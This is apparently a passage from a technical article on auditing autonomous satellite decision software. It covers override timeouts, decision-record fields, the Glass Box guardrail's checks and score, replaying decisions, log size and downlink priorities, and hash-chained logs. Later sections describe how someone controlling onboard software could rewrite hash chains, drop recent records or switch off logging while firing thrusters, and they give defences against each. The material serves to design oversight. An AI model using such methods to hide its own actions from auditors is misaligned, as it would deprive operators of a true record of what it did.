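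This kind of override can safely expire automatically because it loosens the controls, and its expiry tightens them again. If an operator used the same function to suspend a faulty planner, the timeout would restore the planner's authority. A timeout should therefore end extra permissions but never a revocation, which matches ECSS's rule that a disabled function stays off until the ground enables it.

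### What two essays would add

The SPARTA fields show that a program issued a command and whether it had permission, but not what the program knew or what else it could have done. The Space Review's essay on software that allocates satellite services proposes three further records:

- the state the software observed, and how confident it was
- the options it had, with the score it gave each one
- the version of the model in use at that moment

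Suppose the software disconnects a hospital during a crisis to keep a military unit online. The first record might show that its data wrongly listed the hospital as having a working cable link. The scores might show that it could have dropped an entertainment channel instead with almost no harm. The model version might show that engineers had changed the priorities a week earlier.

For defence contracts, the essay also proposes that the log include the authority the software claimed. Buyers would score bids on this requirement and make the supplier demonstrate it before delivery. This is practical because suppliers have little reason to build a feature that no buyer asks for. According to the essay, the methods are already routine in other fields, but it reports no trial on a satellite.

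The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* proposes that the US Space Force require a record of every decision a spacecraft makes when signal delay or jamming rules out human approval. It focuses on when people can see these records, which commanders would audit once contact returned. This proposal, too, has no detailed design or test.

The essay's main example is an early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit that has seconds to avoid an approaching spacecraft. The essay attributes the impossibility of human control to a massive signal delay, but a signal takes only about 0.12 seconds to travel 36,000 kilometres, so most of the delay would come from people assessing the threat and obtaining approval. The log should therefore include the state of the radio link, so that an auditor can tell whether people were unable to make the decision or just too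 slow.

### Glass Box, a checker that writes its own log

Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav (2026), in *Glass Box at Orbit*, specify a guardrail that would also keep an audit log. A neural network on a small satellite proposes an action, and Glass Box compares it with six limits before any command reaches the hardware. It then does one of three things:

- It approves the action, logs it and issues the command.
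- It flags a less serious violation, substitutes a safe default and requests priority for sending the record to Earth.
- It blocks a serious violation, writes a detailed fault record and puts the satellite into safe mode if necessary.

In the paper's worked example, the network wants to search an image for wildfires three minutes before the satellite enters the Earth's shadow.

| Check | Limit | Value | Result |
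|---|---|---|---|
| Spare power during the task | At least 0.5 W | −0.02 W | Fail |
| Temperature | −20 to 70°C | 42.1°C | Pass |
| Collision probability | Below 100 in a million | 2.1 in a million | Pass |
| Battery charge | Above 20% | 31% | Pass |
| Radiation errors per million bits per day | Set maximum | 8.3 | Pass |
| Uncertainty of the network's answer | At most 0.55 | 0.29 | Pass |

Glass Box flags the request and calculates an "explainability score" by adding the weights of the checks that passed. Spare power has a weight of 0.30 and the others 0.14 each, so the score is 5 × 0.14 = 0.70.

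Barma and colleagues want to send this score to Earth with every approved action. But Glass Box approves an action only if it passes all six checks, and the weights add up to 1, so every approved action would score exactly 1. The score is only slightly more informative for flagged actions, because 0.86 could mean either a radiation problem or an uncertain answer. Sending the six separate results would be more useful, and they would fit into a single byte.

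The example also shows why an auditor needs the underlying values, since it contains two mistakes that nobody could find from the score of 0.70 alone. Glass Box postpones the task by six minutes to avoid the eclipse, but at the new time the satellite would have been in the Earth's shadow for only three minutes, and an eclipse in such an orbit typically lasts about half an hour. The paper also gives the expected solar power after the eclipse as more than 4.5 watts, but the satellite would need 4.72 watts to run the task and keep its margin, so the request could fail again.

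Barma and colleagues report that they checked their safety rules with two formal verification tools, but acknowledge that they have no hardware results. Their specification covers the observed state and the network's uncertainty, but not the model version or the alternatives the network rejected, so the log would not meet The Space Review's minimum.

### What happened and why

Traceability means being able to reconstruct what happened, including the inputs, the model version and the resulting command. Explainability means being able to give the reasons in plain language. Jesús Bernal Allende, a space lawyer interviewed in Kratos' *How Is Space Law Adapting to Autonomous Missions?*, considers traceability essential but accepts that explainability is not always possible with a complex model.

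Barma and colleagues say that operators would learn from Glass Box's log why the satellite made each decision, but the log records only why the guardrail allowed or stopped an action. The six results would be the same whether the network proposed the wildfire search because it recognised smoke or because it misread a cloud.

Some developers might use a second model to explain a decision afterwards. The Space Review rejects this because it produces a plausible account rather than a true one. The second model did not make the decision and may invent a reason that fits, so its explanation is not proof, but it can give investigators an idea to test.

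Bernal suggests five questions for judging a log as evidence:

1. Can the operator prove where the data came from?
2. Do the same inputs produce the same result again?
3. Can investigators test the decision against a competing explanation?
4. Has somebody with no stake in the outcome reviewed the evidence?
5. Were the data still valid when the software used them?

An explanation written afterwards does not by itself answer any of these questions. Bernal would also presume a decision invalid if its logs were missing or corrupted, until the operator proved otherwise. This is his own proposal rather than settled law, but it would remove the operator's incentive to lose evidence that a claimant needs to prove fault.

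### Replaying a decision

Investigators can answer Bernal's second question by running the logged inputs through the same version of the model and comparing the result with the logged command. A match is strong evidence that the model produced the command from those inputs. A mismatch may mean that the log is wrong or incomplete, that a different version was running, or that a hardware fault disturbed the calculation. Repeating a position calculation on Perseverance exposed damaged memory in this way.

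Replay can also test an explanation. Suppose a network commands an unusually strong torque, and engineers suspect a false wheel-speed reading like those on InnoCube. They replay the original record to reproduce the torque, then repeat the calculation with the reading corrected. They also have to correct every other input calculated from that reading, or they will test a combination of inputs that could never occur. If the torque returns to normal, the false reading explains the command. If it hardly changes, they need another explanation.

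Replaying a decision exactly requires the model, its main inputs and any random choices made during the run. Glass Box, for example, estimates uncertainty by running the network 20 times with randomly chosen parts switched off. Without the same random choices, a replay could give 0.56 instead of 0.54 and fail a check that the original passed. If a model remembers earlier inputs, investigators also need the contents of its memory. Different processors may round numbers differently, so the operator should replay decisions on a copy of the flight computer or decide beforehand how far a replay may differ from the original.

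Replaying the model's calculation provides better evidence than an explanation generated afterwards, provided the operator has kept everything the calculation needs. Replay shows what the model did with its inputs, but not whether the inputs were accurate or the decision was wise.

### A decision record in 248 bytes

The following record is based on InnoCube's wheel-control network, which takes in 39 numbers once a second and outputs three torques. The record also includes two hashes and a watchdog score like the one on AFRL's satellite. A hash is a short, fixed-length number calculated from a larger set of data, and even a tiny change in the data produces a completely different hash.

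| Field | Bytes | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 39 inputs of four bytes each | 156 | What data the network used |
| Three torques of four bytes each | 12 | What it ordered |
| Time | 8 | When it decided |
| Hash of the model | 32 | Which version was running |
| Authority identifier | 4 | Which permission and limits applied |
| Watchdog score | 4 | How well the watchdog expected it to perform |
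| Hash of the previous record | 32 | Whether somebody has altered an earlier record |
| Total | 248 | |

The model hash and authority identifier are only references to the model file and the list of permissions, so the operator also has to keep both for auditors to look up.

The time field needs to be precise enough to distinguish consecutive decisions. An older list of requirements in The Aerospace Corporation's *Not knowing that you were attacked, or attack was attempted* specifies time stamps in steps of 1.5 seconds. With steps that long, two decisions by a network that decides once a second could have the same time stamp. An eight-byte field allows much finer steps.

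InnoCube's network calculates its torques directly, so it has no scored alternatives to log. For software that compares ten options, each with three torques and a score, logging the alternatives would add 160 bytes. If a guardrail can change the command, the record also needs the torques the wheels received, another 12 bytes.

At one decision a second, a 15-minute session produces:

900 records × 248 bytes = 223,200 bytes

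At an assumed rate of 9.6 kilobits per second, a 12-minute pass can carry:

720 seconds × 9,600 bits ÷ 8 = 864,000 bytes

The log would therefore take up about a quarter of a pass. If the network ran all day, it would produce 21.4 million bytes, enough to fill about 25 passes.

### Making the log smaller

The spacecraft can shorten its log without losing information. It could send the model hash and authority identifier once per session, and again whenever either changes. Of the 39 input numbers, 16 describe the state one second earlier, three repeat the last command, and four are calculated from other inputs. If the software passes the older values on unchanged, the ground can rebuild these 23 numbers from the rest of the log, so the spacecraft need not send them.

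The ground can also recalculate the hash of each record. The spacecraft therefore only has to send one hash a minute for comparison.

| What the spacecraft sends | Bytes per decision | 15-minute session | Passes for a full day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 248 | 223,200 bytes | 24.8 |
| Model and authority only once | 212 | 190,800 bytes | 21.2 |
| Also without redundant inputs | 120 | 108,000 bytes | 12.0 |
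| Also with one hash a minute | 88, plus the hash | 79,680 bytes | 8.9 |

The shorter versions are more fragile because if one record is lost, the ground can no longer rebuild all the inputs of the next one or check the hashes for that minute. Remote Agent's engineers had the same difficulty with packets that made sense only alongside earlier ones. The spacecraft should therefore keep the complete records until the ground confirms it has received the shorter versions intact.

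### What to send first

Even the shortest version would take almost nine passes a day, so a satellite that runs its network continuously has to choose.

| Order | Data | Use |
|---|---|---|
| First | The latest hash, changes of model or permission, refused commands, overrides, guardrail interventions and watchdog alarms | Deciding whether to revoke authority now |
| Next | A summary of each minute | Finding periods that need a closer look |
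| On request | Complete records | Replaying particular decisions |

A summary could contain the lowest watchdog score, the largest pointing error, the highest wheel speed and the number of decisions. It should use extremes because an average could hide a violation that lasted one second. At 64 bytes a minute, a day's summaries would take up about a tenth of a pass. If a summary looked suspicious, controllers could request the complete records from two minutes before the event to two minutes after it. These 240 records would take 50 seconds to send.

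Controllers should request a few minutes of records chosen at random, as well as the records the watchdog marked. Otherwise, they would miss failures the watchdog did not detect, and the random sample would also help them estimate how often it was wrong.

The proposals set very different deadlines for reporting to the ground. The Aerospace Corporation asks for information on unauthorized use to arrive within three minutes, while Glass Box allows two orbits, or a little over three hours, for any flagged anomaly. A satellite that is in contact for ten minutes of each 96-minute orbit can meet the three-minute deadline only during a pass or through a relay. If it has no pass for eight hours, it misses both deadlines. An operator that adopts either deadline has to book enough ground stations to meet it.

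The older SPARTA list requires storage for a week of audit records, or about 150 megabytes for the complete 248-byte record. It also requires alerts when the storage is 95, 99 and 100 per cent full. After the 99 per cent alert, about 1 hour and 40 minutes of space would remain, which may be less than the wait for the next pass. Engineers therefore need to decide before launch what the spacecraft may overwrite. Routine records that have already reached Earth should be overwritten first, and records of overrides and alarms last.

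The spacecraft should also have a second log that takes over if the main one fails. The operator could make the loss of both logs a kill condition for an optional experiment such as InnoCube's, but should not do so for collision avoidance, because moving without a record is better than staying on a collision course.

### How hash chaining exposes altered records

The last field in each record contains the hash of the previous record, which links the records in a chain. Real hashes in this format are 32 bytes long, but the table uses two characters for each.

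| Record | Watchdog score | Hash of the previous record | Its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | None | A7 |
| 2 | 0.42 | A7 | 3C |
| 3 | 0.88 | 3C | E1 |

Suppose somebody changes the low score in record 2 to 0.92 to hide it. The hash of record 2 changes from 3C to, say, 58, which no longer matches the 3C stored in record 3. They could write 58 into record 3, but that would change record 3's own hash, E1. If ground controllers had already received E1, they would notice the difference. Removing record 2 would break the chain in the same way.

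A hash chain protects the log only if there is a copy on the ground. Someone who controlled the onboard computer could change a record and recalculate every later hash within seconds, and the new chain would be consistent. They could also delete the most recent records without breaking any link. The spacecraft should therefore start every pass by sending its latest hash and record count. At 9.6 kilobits per second, a 32-byte hash takes less than 0.03 seconds to send.

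This still leaves the records written since the last pass unprotected. A separate logging unit could sign each hash with a key that the decision software cannot read, so an attacker who controlled only the decision software could not produce convincing replacement records. The older SPARTA list requires cryptographic protection for the log but does not specify a method. The Space Review's second essay calls for immutable records, which a hash chain cannot guarantee because it reveals alterations but cannot restore the original data.

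### False inputs and missing events

A hash chain protects whatever the software recorded, true or false. If DART had kept a hash-chained log, the chain would have preserved the spacecraft's false position estimates, and investigators would still have needed outside evidence to expose them.

The chain also stays intact if an event is never logged. Somebody could switch off the recording of thruster commands, fire the thrusters and switch the recording back on, and each record would still match the next. The Aerospace Corporation's *AU-12(3)* addresses this by requiring a record of every change to the logging settings, including who made it and when, and a notification to mission control.

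A fixed schedule also helps reveal missing records. A network that decides once a second should produce 900 records in 15 minutes, so a log with 870 is missing 30, even if its chain is unbroken. This check does not work for rare events, such as commands to fire a thruster, because nobody knows how many to expect.

To reveal entries missing from the decision log, the spacecraft needs a second record from a part that the decision software does not control. For example, the unit that drives the thrusters could count each firing and send the total to Earth. If it counted 14 firings and the decision log contained 13, the auditor would know that one was missing.
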